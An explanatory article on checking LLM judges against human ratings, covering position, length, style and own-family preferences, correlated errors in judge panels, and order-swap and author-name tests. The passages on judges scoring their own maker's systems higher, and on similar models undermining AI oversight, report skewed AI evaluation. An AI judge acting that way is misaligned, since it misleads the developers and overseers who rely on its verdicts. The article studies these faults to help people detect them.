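# Checking LLM judges against people: how to detect and bound the systematic preferences of language-model evaluators

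## What LLM judges produce and what can be wrong with it

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates the output of an AI system. A developer gives it a user's request with one or two answers, and it returns a score or names the better answer. Much of what language models write, such as advice, summaries, explanations and letters, has no answer key, so the standard way to compare two systems was to ask people which wrote better text. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether strong models could replace human judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons in which neither side declared a tie, while two human experts agreed with each other on 81%. This result helped make the method popular, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether the other 15% of verdicts consistently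 favored certain kinds of answers.

### One judgment, from prompt to verdict

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees one request and two answers. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) gives a complete example. Han and Kim took 4,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous systems and vote for the better one. They gave the same requests and answers to five judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The prompt describes the model as an impartial evaluator, then presents the request and the two answers, labelled A and B, without the names of the systems, followed by the question "Which response better serves the user's request?" The model may write three sentences of justification and must end with a line that reads A, B or tie. A short program extracts that line, and nothing else the model wrote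 affects the result.

Han and Kim then ran every comparison again with the two answers swapped. They recorded a win if the same system won both times and a tie otherwise. Zheng and colleagues describe an alternative that calls the judge only once per comparison, with the answers in random order. Over many comparisons, both systems then benefit about equally from any advantage of the first position.

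Zheng and colleagues used a longer prompt. They listed what to consider (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) and told the judge to disregard position, length and names. Even so, in a deliberately hard test with two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the answers swapped positions only 65% of the time.

### From verdicts to win rates, rankings and training data

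A system's win rate is its average score over all comparisons, where a win counts as 1, a tie as one half and a loss as 0. A system with 90 wins, 40 ties and 70 losses in 200 comparisons has a win rate of (90 + 20) / 200, or 55%.

Evaluators comparing more than two systems usually want a ranking, and they often use the Bradley–Terry model to produce one. The model gives each system i a positive strength s_i and sets the probability that i beats j at s_i / (s_i + s_j), so a system twice as strong as its opponent should win two times in three. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that best account for the observed verdicts, and this doesn't require comparing every pair. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) used 50,000 judged comparisons to score 5,000 written arguments, which form about 12.5 million possible pairs.

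The fitting step does not make the verdicts more reliable. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) warns that it can turn unreliable verdicts into rankings that look good but miss true preference. In Han and Kim's data, the ranking changed with the judge. Human voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine systems, while two newer Anthropic models, acting as judges, ranked it fourth.

Individual verdicts can also serve as preference data. Each record holds a request, the answer the judge chose and the answer it rejected. Developers use these records to train a reward model, which scores answers and can steer the training of other models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used a range of language models to label pairs in this way, giving them a lightly edited version of its own guideline for human annotators and up to eight worked examples. A judge's systematic preferences do more damage here than in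 a report, because the next model may learn to write whatever the judge favours.

### Why judges replaced people, and how often anyone checks

Price explains much of the appeal of LLM judges. Han and Kim paid about USD 157 for 60,000 judge responses, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments from experts and valued their time at USD 48,500, or about USD 16 per judgment. Ordinary annotators cost far less. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which studies the labelling of TikTok comments for hate speech, reports 8.3 cents per human label and 0.1 cents per GPT-5.2 label. Comparing two long answers takes a person longer than labelling a single comment.

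Time matters as much. When *STATe-of-Thoughts* later asked people to compare pairs of arguments, a 12-question survey took 13.5 minutes on average. At that pace, the 50,000 machine comparisons would have taken people more than 900 hours.

The use of LLM judges has grown quickly. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four computational-linguistics conferences, and analysed the 3,334 that dealt with open-ended text generation. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of those papers used an LLM judge. By 2025, 46% did, while the share using human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%. After adjustment for year, task and venue, papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to also report a human evaluation, so the judges were not simply replacing people.

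Most papers that use an LLM judge don't compare its results with those of a human evaluation. In 2025, 16% of all the papers made this comparison, about a third of those that used a judge. From 2020 to 2025, 679 papers used an LLM judge, 433 of them also had a human evaluation, and 254 compared the results. That is 37% of the papers with a judge and under 8% of all papers. Of the 179 that had both kinds of evaluation but did not compare them, three quarters had applied at least one criterion to both, so they could easily have compared the results. The counts depend on automatic extraction, but Yang and colleagues had researchers reread 90 papers, and their readings matched the extraction on whether a comparison existed in 88.9% of cases.

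That count does not distinguish thorough checks from token ones. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found 49 studies that used LLM judges in healthcare, where one might expect more caution. Thirteen involved no human expert in validating the judge, and another 21 involved one to four.

### What counts as a correct verdict

Some questions have a known correct answer, so an LLM judge's verdict can be checked without human raters. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge two assistants' answers to an elementary arithmetic problem about the price of ten books. The correct total was 280 dollars, and the assistants had answered 115 and 295. GPT-4 judged 295 correct, although it reached 280 when given the problem alone. Adding a reference solution to the prompt can reduce such errors. On a small set of mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong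 solution in 14 of 20 trials with the standard prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. Tasks with checkable answers also include writing code that can be tested, and Yang and colleagues left all such tasks out of their survey.

There is no answer key for which of two condolence letters is better, so "correct" can only mean the verdict of a specified group of people under specified instructions. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats the ratings of human experts as the quantity to estimate and the judge's ratings as cheap auxiliary measurements. People in the group will often disagree, so the target is the human win rate, which is the share of comparisons that members of the group, following those instructions, would decide in a system's favour.

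A judge could agree with one group of people and not with another. Zheng and colleagues used two groups: 58 expert labellers, mostly graduate students, who compared different models' answers to a fixed set of questions, and anonymous visitors who voted on answers to their own requests. In Han and Kim's study, the two larger Anthropic judges agreed with the Arena voters less than a small, cheap model from the same company did. The larger models may have given more weight to correctness and less to presentation, though Han and Kim did not test this explanation. They also caution that agreeing with the voters does not make a verdict more correct in any wider sense. A team that cares about factual accuracy should not use casual voters as its target. Any human target also inherits the weaknesses of human ratings.

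Using a judge's ratings to predict something other than the quality it rates requires separate evidence. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, had a judge rate how informative news headlines were and compared the ratings with how often readers clicked. Across 183 headline changes, differences in the rating accounted for about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks, after correction for noise. Even a judge that measured informativeness perfectly could be useless for predicting clicks.

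This definition also determines what counts as a bias. People may themselves prefer longer answers. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* that removing a preference that people and judges share would move the judge further from people. So a judge's preference for longer answers is a bias only to the extent that it differs from the target group's.

### Random error and systematic preference

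Take an invented case. A company has an old and a new version of a customer-support assistant. Its customers, if they compared the answers, would choose each version exactly half the time. The new version writes longer answers and the judge favours them somewhat: where a customer prefers the new version the judge agrees 90% of the time, and where a customer prefers the old version it agrees only 70% of the time. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula for what happens next. Let π be the human win rate of the new version, q₁ the judge's rate of agreement where people prefer the new version, and q₀ its rate of agreement where they prefer the old. Leaving ties aside, the judge's win rate for the new version tends towards

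p = π · q₁ + (1 − π) · (1 − q₀)

which here is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. The two versions are equal and the judge puts the new one at 60%. The difference between the judge's win rate and the human one on the same comparisons is the directional gap, Δ, and in this case it is +10 points.

The company will see some other number near 60%, because chance affects which requests enter the sample and, to a lesser degree, the judge's verdicts on a given run. The usual 95% margin for this random part of the error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) for n independent comparisons, so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves it.

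| Comparisons | Typical judge result | 95% interval | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 50.4% to 69.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 57.0% to 63.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 59.0% to 61.0% | 50% |

After 100 comparisons, one end of the interval is within half a point of the true value, and a cautious analyst might call the result inconclusive. After 10,000, the same analyst would announce a clear win for the new version. The interval shows how precisely the company has measured the judge's preference, but it doesn't account for the difference between that preference and the customers'.

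Mistakes do less harm when they are equally likely whichever version people prefer, but they can still distort the win rate. Suppose the judge agrees with people 80% of the time in both cases. If the two systems are equal, the mistakes cancel and the win rate is 50%. If people prefer the new version 70% of the time, the formula gives 62%. The new version still leads, but by less. The same is true for any judge that makes mistakes but whose accuracy is above 50% and the same on both sides.

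Even slightly unequal accuracy can reverse the conclusion. Schultzberg gives the example of a judge that passes or fails each answer separately. It recognises 95% of bad answers from both versions, but it recognises 90% of the old version's good answers and only 87% of the new version's. The new version is better, with 65% good answers against 63%. But the judge passes 58.3% of the new version's answers and 58.55% of the old version's, so a gain of 2 points appears as a loss of a quarter of a point. A larger test would only make the loss look more certain.

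Real judges show the same pattern. Han and Kim took 23 pairs of systems on which the human win rate stood at least 10 points away from one half, and asked how many verdicts a judge needed before it reliably picked the side that people had picked. Two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, needed only 25 on 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs. Those judges were less noisy than individual people. The other three never got there on 6, 8 and 16 pairs, at sizes of up to 100 verdicts per pair, because their win rates sat on the wrong side of one half or too close to it. (The worst of them, GPT-6 Luna, ran with its reasoning switched off, which may have hurt it.)

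Repeating a judgment does not expose the problem either. Flash-Lite returned the same results in every run on about 500 comparisons, yet it scored systems from Google, its own maker, 15.5 points higher than the human voters did.

### The documented preferences

Google's guidance on LLM judges, as Lagonsin reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026), names four preferences that recur throughout the research.

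- Order: judges favour an answer for the place it occupies, and Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found this to a severe degree in two widely consistent judges already in production use.
- Length: judges may favour an answer because it is longer, as GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 did in 91% of trials when Zheng and colleagues padded answers with reworded copies of their own lists, although Norman and colleagues measured only a very small effect across 21 judges under one pairwise rubric.
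- Style: judges give undue weight to grammar and formatting, and they reward a confident tone even, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), when the content is incorrect.
- Own family: judges tend to favour text from themselves or from related models, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it scored Anthropic's systems 10 points above the human voters in Han and Kim's data, though Haiku 4.5, from the same company, scored them 10 points below.

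The exceptions above are a reason not to apply a figure published for one judge to another. The list is also incomplete. All five judges in Han and Kim's study scored Mistral's and Alibaba's systems 3 to 19 points lower than the voters did. Neither company made any of the judges, and Han and Kim conclude that a system's provider does not by itself explain the pattern.

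## Why agreement among LLM judges cannot rule out a shared bias

An evaluator who distrusts one judge can use a judge panel, which combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. Suppose the company with the customer-support assistant uses three judges, each from a different maker. All three favour the new version, and any two of them agree on four comparisons out of five. The company no longer needs to worry that the result reflects one model's unusual preference. But all three may favour long answers more than its customers do, and that shared preference would also make the judges agree with one another.

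### Two worlds with the same votes

The three judges compare the old and new versions on the same 1,000 customer requests. The table groups the requests by how many judges voted for the new version. The company has not asked its customers which answers they prefer, so the last two columns show two possibilities for what those preferences might be.

| Judges voting for the new version | Requests | Customers prefer the new version (World A) | Customers prefer the new version (World B) |
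|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 450 | 400 | 360 |
| 2 of 3 | 150 | 100 | 90 |
| 1 of 3 | 150 | 60 | 30 |
| 0 of 3 | 250 | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 500 |

The majority of the panel chooses the new version on 600 requests. In World A that is exactly the human win rate. In World B customers like the two versions equally, and the panel has a directional gap of +10 points. (World B is the example from the previous section, with the panel's majority in place of the single judge.)

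If each judge is the odd one out equally often, each gives the new version a win rate of 60%, any two agree on 800 requests, and all three agree on 700. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, is 0.58 for each pair of judges. The company can compute all these figures from the votes alone, so they are the same in both worlds.

The company can't find out which world it is in by analyzing the votes further or collecting more from LLM judges. It could measure how often the judges pick the longer answer, but the result would be the same in both worlds because the answers and votes are the same. It could also run the judges again, reword the prompt or add a fourth judge. But a judge's output depends on the model and the prompt, and neither contains the customers' unrecorded preferences, so any new votes would be equally likely in World A and World B.

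These votes are consistent with any human win rate from 0 to 100%, not just 60% or 50%, because they don't constrain the customers' choices. To narrow the range, the company has to assume something about how the judges' votes relate to people's choices, for instance that each judge is usually right and that the judges' mistakes are independent. Statistical models that estimate accuracy from votes alone also rely on such assumptions. The assumptions may be reasonable, but someone has to check them against human choices.

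Even the panel's overall accuracy would not show whether the judges share a bias. In both worlds the majority differs from the customers on 200 requests, but in World A 100 of these mistakes favour each version, while in World B 150 favour the new version and 50 the old.

### What averaging removes

A simple equation shows which errors a panel can reduce. Suppose each judge gives a score from 0 to 100 for how strongly it favours the new version's answer. For request i and judge j, write the score as

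y_ij = h_i + b_i + e_ij

Here h_i is the percentage of customers who would choose the new version's answer to that request, b_i is the bias that all the judges share, and e_ij is judge j's private error. Assume that the private errors average zero, are independent of one another and all have variance σ². The average score of k judges is then

h_i + b_i + (e_i1 + … + e_ik) / k

and the variance of the last term is σ²/k. The shared bias has no k under it. Suppose it is 10 points on every request and a single judge's private error has a standard deviation of 30 points.

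| Judges | Shared bias | Standard deviation of the averaged private error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30.0 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| 9 | 10 | 10.0 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.0 | 10.4 |

The typical total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the remaining variance. Going from one judge to nine more than halves this error, which helps anyone who needs a verdict on a single request. A win rate also averages over requests, so with nine judges and 1,000 requests, the private errors add only about 0.3 points of noise, but the win rate is still 10 points too high.

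Majority voting can enlarge a shared bias. Suppose customers are evenly divided on every request, and each judge independently votes for the new version with a probability of 60%. A single judge will report a win rate of about 60%, but a majority of nine judges will pick the new version 73% of the time, and a majority of 101 will pick it about 98% of the time. Averaging the votes would keep the win rate at about 60%, which is still above the customers' 50%.

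### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much real judges err together, using nine models from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two statements and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item, took the most common human label as correct, and marked each judge right or wrong on each item. The third dataset instead asks for a choice between two hypotheses.

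Kohli then computed the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. The correlation is zero if knowing which items one judge gets wrong doesn't help predict which the other gets wrong, and one if both are wrong on exactly the same items. On the first dataset, the average correlation across the 36 pairs was 0.391.

The effective number of votes translates that correlation into a number of independent judges. Take k judges whose errors all have variance v and pairwise correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is the sum of k variances, each v, and k(k − 1) covariances, each ρv, divided by k². This simplifies to

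(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Independent judges numbering n would have an average error with variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

and for Kohli's panel

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

Nine judges therefore carry about as much information as two independent ones. As k grows, n_eff approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, here 2.56, so no number of similarly correlated judges would carry as much information as three independent ones. Five judges already reach 1.95. The formula assumes that all pairs are equally correlated. The actual correlations ranged from 0.161 to 0.603, but a method without that assumption gave an n_eff of 2.16.

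Kohli also simulated what nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would achieve together, allowing for some items being harder for all judges.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Nine independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (inference) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choice of hypothesis) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
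| RewardBench (pairwise preference) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

RewardBench, the dataset closest to ordinary LLM judging, pairs each request with two answers, one of which its makers labeled as better. The judges were much more accurate there, yet their errors correlated even more strongly, at 0.44, so the nine judges' votes were equivalent to only 1.99 independent votes.

Even unanimous verdicts, which an evaluator would trust most, can contain shared errors. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items. Agreement was still somewhat informative, since the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the items where at least one judge dissented. But in a comparison of two systems, a 9.1% error rate on unanimous items could move one system's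 win rate on those items by 9.1 points if every error favoured it, enough to turn a narrow loss into a clear win.

Some of the judges' shared errors in Kohli's study pointed the same way. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and on 26 of these the panel answered "contradiction", although this was the correct label for only 16.5% of the whole sample. These errors were not all clear-cut, however. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the third of the sample on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the human annotators had chosen the panel's label. The judges often sided with a sizeable human minority, and because they did so together, using nine judges gave no protection.

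Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The two OpenAI models had an error correlation of 0.437 and the two Meta models 0.435, against an average of 0.389 for judges from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.603). When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the full panel provided. New prompt wording and a higher sampling temperature barely changed the result, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

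More complex ways of combining the votes did not help much either. Kohli tried weighting judges by their measured accuracy and, separately, a standard method that infers each judge's error rates from the votes. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges on any dataset. A third method, which gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

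Every one of these figures depends on the human labels. Two judges that give the same answer may both be right or both be wrong, so votes alone show how often judges agree but not how often they err together. Kohli recommends reporting the effective number of votes as a routine diagnostic for panels, which requires human labels.

The effective number of votes also doesn't measure the direction of the errors. The three judges are worth about 1.6 votes in both worlds above, although only World B has a directional gap. The number depends on how the judges' errors vary together from item to item, and a constant bias doesn't change that. In the score equation, nine judges could count as nine full votes while all of them scored exactly 10 points too high on every request. A low effective number of votes means that the panel's unanimity is weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests. To learn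 which system benefits, an evaluator has to compare the judges' win rate with the human one.

Three of Kohli's four datasets test inference, and the fourth has designated right answers, so none of them shows how judges behave on, say, two equally accurate letters that differ in tone. The models, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are no longer the newest. Kohli also reports that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but the calculation draws ten labels per item at random from the 100, which treats annotators as interchangeable and removes the effect of any one annotator's habits. The human figure still helps to estimate the effect of ambiguity. Labels drawn this way are independent once the item is fixed, but they are worth fewer than ten votes because an ambiguous item makes everyone more likely to depart from the majority. On MNLI, the human figure corresponds to an error correlation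 of about 0.08, so this kind of ambiguity can explain only a small part of the judges' 0.391.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

Larger surveys suggest that the pattern isn't limited to Kohli's nine models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models with the same maker or the same architecture shared more errors, but the errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models had neither in common. Some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and Kim and colleagues note that accurate models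 may gravitate to those, in which case part of the overlap comes from the questions.

Raw agreement is a poor guide to this kind of similarity, because two good models agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured agreement beyond what the models' accuracy implies. In its basic form the measure is

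κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement and the models' stated probabilities enter the calculation. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. If the trend continues, replacing a panel's members with stronger models will make each judge better and the group less independent.

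Goel and colleagues also tested whether judges reward models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing a reference answer, and the marks were compared with the models' accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate (51% against 41%). The effect extended beyond model families. Every judge gave models with errors similar to its own higher marks than their accuracy explained, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. So a judge from a company that built none of the systems being judged can still favour one that makes similar mistakes. The evidence is correlational and covers only questions that have multiple-choice versions. Goel and colleagues point out that proving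 a cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do.

More recent models show the same pattern on tasks closer to everyday judging. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek rate essays, dialogues and chatbot answers on the same written criteria that people had used. They also tested Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no explanation, and expected a judge built so differently to make different mistakes. But on all seven sets of graded ratings, the four judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For HelpSteer2, a collection of rated assistant replies, the average agreement was 0.66 among judges and 0.31 between judges and people, on a scale where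 1 is perfect.

Rao and Callison-Burch then picked Jev's 84 most confident errors on these sets. The three LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on them, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Independent errors would have produced about 50%. The rate stayed between 94.8% and 97.2% with more reasoning effort and with more expensive models from the same companies.

The judges in the comparison with Jev were all harsher than human raters on essays by English learners. In the human labels, 36.3% of scores were in the top two of five levels, while no judge put more than 4.2% there. A team that used this panel to decide whether essays were good enough would have gotten unanimous but far too harsh answers. Part of the gap comes from rounding, since nearly half of the human averages fell midway between two levels and the researchers rounded them up. The raters may also have followed conventions that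 the written criteria did not mention, in which case fuller instructions might bring the judges' scores closer to theirs. A second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, scored the essays much more as people did, so automatic judges need not be this harsh.

The reason LLM judges make similar errors is still unclear. Rao and Callison-Burch list shared training data, literal reading of the criteria and a tendency to avoid top marks as possible causes, but say their data cannot distinguish between them. Judges may also make similar errors because they were trained on data that another model labelled. The Decider's published training code, for example, uses an OpenAI model to label artificial examples.

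### Two cases with human ratings

The studies so far mostly concern questions with a right answer or ratings of general quality. A clinical study from Rwanda includes a criterion on which the LLM judges were nearly unanimous and local clinicians were not. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) took questions from Rwandan community health workers and collected answers written by five language models and by local clinicians. Six other Rwandan clinicians and five LLM judges scored the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including medical accuracy, clarity, understanding of local conditions and potential for demographic bias.

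Virtually all the judges gave every answer a perfect score on demographic bias, across a set of roughly 3,000. The clinicians' scores were lower and more varied. This criterion would have looked the most reliable of the eleven in a quality check based on agreement, but no judge or panel scored it closely enough to the clinicians to meet the study's test of equivalence.

On the other criteria, the judges' errors differed, so combining their scores could help. GPT-5 was much harsher than the clinicians and Gemini 2.5 Pro much more lenient, so their errors partly offset each other. Williams and colleagues built three panels from the five judges. The best panel, weighted to fit the clinicians' scores as closely as possible, matched the clinicians on five criteria. The best single judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched them on four, and a panel with equal weights matched them on one. But no choice of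 weights could have helped with demographic bias, because the judges all gave perfect scores on that criterion and any weighted average of those scores would also be perfect.

Across all criteria in the study, mean agreement (kappa) was 0.53 between two LLM judges, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between a judge and a clinician. The gap between 0.53 and 0.22 doesn't prove a shared bias, because clinicians' scores are noisy and noise lowers agreement with anyone. If judges and clinicians were measuring the same quality and differed only in how much random error they made, agreement between the groups should be near the geometric mean of the agreement within them, √(0.53 × 0.32), or about 0.41. The observed 0.22 suggests that the judges had something in common that the clinicians lacked. This calculation is rough because it treats kappa as a correlation. The clinicians' 0.32 is also probably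 too high, because they had discussed their scores and settled differences of more than one point, and a lower figure would bring the expected value closer to 0.22.

The judges' scores differ from a view that a few clinicians reached through discussion, and the study did not record what each clinician thought beforehand. Williams and colleagues also allow that a language model may sometimes disagree with clinicians because it is right. Even then, the judges' perfect scores would mislead a health service that wants to know whether Rwandan clinicians would see bias in an answer. A few clinicians cannot settle on their own whether the bias is really there, however. The judges' prompt contained the full scoring criteria and four examples of human scores, but Williams and colleagues think that adding detailed Rwandan guidelines and other local context might have narrowed the gap.

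In a second case, the LLM judges look like an independent check but may not be one. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 language models a questionnaire about their own behaviour and collected 2,500 of their answers to ordinary requests. Three LLM judges rated all the answers, with no judge rating models from its own maker, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

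One of the five traits was responsiveness, roughly how far a model adapts to the user, structures its answers and engages with the request. The models' descriptions of themselves on a questionnaire correlated 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings, so what the judges shared with the self-descriptions was largely missing from the human ratings. Length and formatting did not account for this overlap. When both were held constant, the correlation between self-descriptions and judges was 0.67. Without the human ratings, the questionnaire and the judges would have seemed to support each other. Even a comparison of the judges with people would have looked reassuring, because they agreed fairly well, at 0.59.

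This evidence is only suggestive. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of .042 in a single test, without correction for the other four traits examined, none of which showed the same clear pattern. A simpler explanation is that one underlying quality drives all three measures, and each reflects it with some noise. The correlation between self-descriptions and people should then be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed 0.18 is lower, but with only 25 models the shortfall could be chance, and Contreras does not rule this explanation out.

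### What a diverse panel is still good for

When most evaluators relied on a single large model such as GPT-4, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed using a panel of smaller models from different families. Across six datasets, the panel did better than a single large judge, showed less favouritism towards particular models and cost less than a seventh as much. Kohli's finding that the best single judge usually equals or beats the panel is consistent with this. In Kohli's reading, Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, and a panel can beat its average member while losing to its best one. An evaluator without human labels doesn't know which member is best, so the panel may well be the safer choice.

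Using a diverse panel of judges is most effective at reducing preferences that belong to one judge. Suppose three judges from different makers each add 10 points to the win rate of systems from their own maker and treat all others fairly. Averaging over the panel shrinks the advantage to 3.3 points, and if each maker has one system in the contest, all three get the same advantage and their order doesn't change. A system from a fourth company would still have a 3.3-point disadvantage. Averaging does not shrink the preferences that all the judges share. In Han and Kim's data, all five judges scored Mistral's and Alibaba's systems lower than the human voters did, so every weighted average of the five does too.

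On some factual tasks, a panel can be very accurate even though its judges' errors overlap. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used LLM judges to check labels in an Amazon product catalogue. The judges read a product description and decided whether it supported a claim such as "colour: silver", contradicted it or left it open. The panel had 21 judges, made up of seven models with three prompts each. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes, close to Kohli's figure. The panel still did better than every individual judge.

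That comparison somewhat favors the panel, because Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original computer-generated labels without human review wherever the panel's majority agreed with them, which happened in 89% of cases. Their audit is stronger evidence. An expert checked 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12, all in cases where at least one judge had dissented. The expert overturned none of the 100 audited labels on which the panel was unanimous. Unanimity was a good sign of a correct label for this kind of question, where the answer is usually in the product text and taste matters little. But it took human review to establish this, and with no errors in 100 checked cases, the true error rate among unanimous labels could still be as high as 3%.

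## What can be tested without human labels

The company with the customer-support assistant can find some of its judges' faults without asking anyone, though it can't learn from their votes which version its customers prefer. In a perturbation test, the company changes something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers, and runs the judge again. If the verdict consistently changes too, the judge has a fault, regardless of what customers prefer. LLM verdicts are cheap, so it makes sense to run these tests before paying people to judge the answers.

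### Swapping the order of the answers

The company runs every comparison in both orders and counts how often the two results match. Han and Kim report this figure for each of their five judges. They also compared each judge's ranking of nine systems with the human voters' ranking, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones.

| Judge | Same result in both orders | Kendall's tau with the human ranking |
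|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 0.17 |

Opus was the most consistent judge, but Haiku and Flash-Lite ranked the systems more like the voters did. A judge that scores 0.67 orders four more of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the voters than a judge that scores 0.89.

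A verdict can also change between runs by chance. To separate chance from a preference for one position, the company can repeat some comparisons in the same order, then swap the order and count how often the judge sticks with each position. If it picks whichever answer comes first on 120 requests and whichever comes second on 30, it favours the first position. A split of 75 and 75 suggests close calls. Flash-Lite's results didn't vary between identical runs, so nearly all of its 14% inconsistency came from the order.

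If a verdict changes when the answers are swapped, counting it as a tie stops a position preference from helping either version, although the extra ties pull the win rate towards 50%. Swapping can't detect a preference for features of the answer itself, such as length, tone or formatting, because they move with the answer, so a judge that always chose the longer answer would never change its verdict.

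### Changing only the author's name

A judge may also react to who supposedly wrote a text. An evaluator can test this by submitting the same text under different names. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) used four unpublished texts that Popov wrote without help from a language model. Each text appeared under six filenames, one neutral and five that named Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the source. Three judges scored the writing from 0 to 10, and each judge scored every combination of text and filename 152 times.

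GPT-6.1 Sol scored texts 0.09 points lower on average when they carried a language model's name than when they carried the neutral filename or "Sergey". Gemini 4 Argon scored them 0.20 lower, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 0.12 higher. The effect on a single text could be much larger. Sonnet scored texts 0.10 points lower on average under Claude's name than under a rival's, but it scored a sample exam answer 0.75 higher under Claude's name and a book excerpt 0.56 lower.

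Four texts are a small sample, so Popov repeated the test on 90 texts written by language models. For Sonnet, only 18% of the variation due to labels was constant across texts, compared with about 63% for each of the other two judges. Someone who tests a judge on only one or two texts could therefore easily miss the effect or get its direction wrong.

The way the judge receives the text matters too. Popov put the filename in the prompt because the service used for the test removes filenames. There, the Claude label raised the exam answer's score from 3.56 to 4.25, but in a small extra run with uploaded files, it lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. The test should use the same set-up as the real evaluation.

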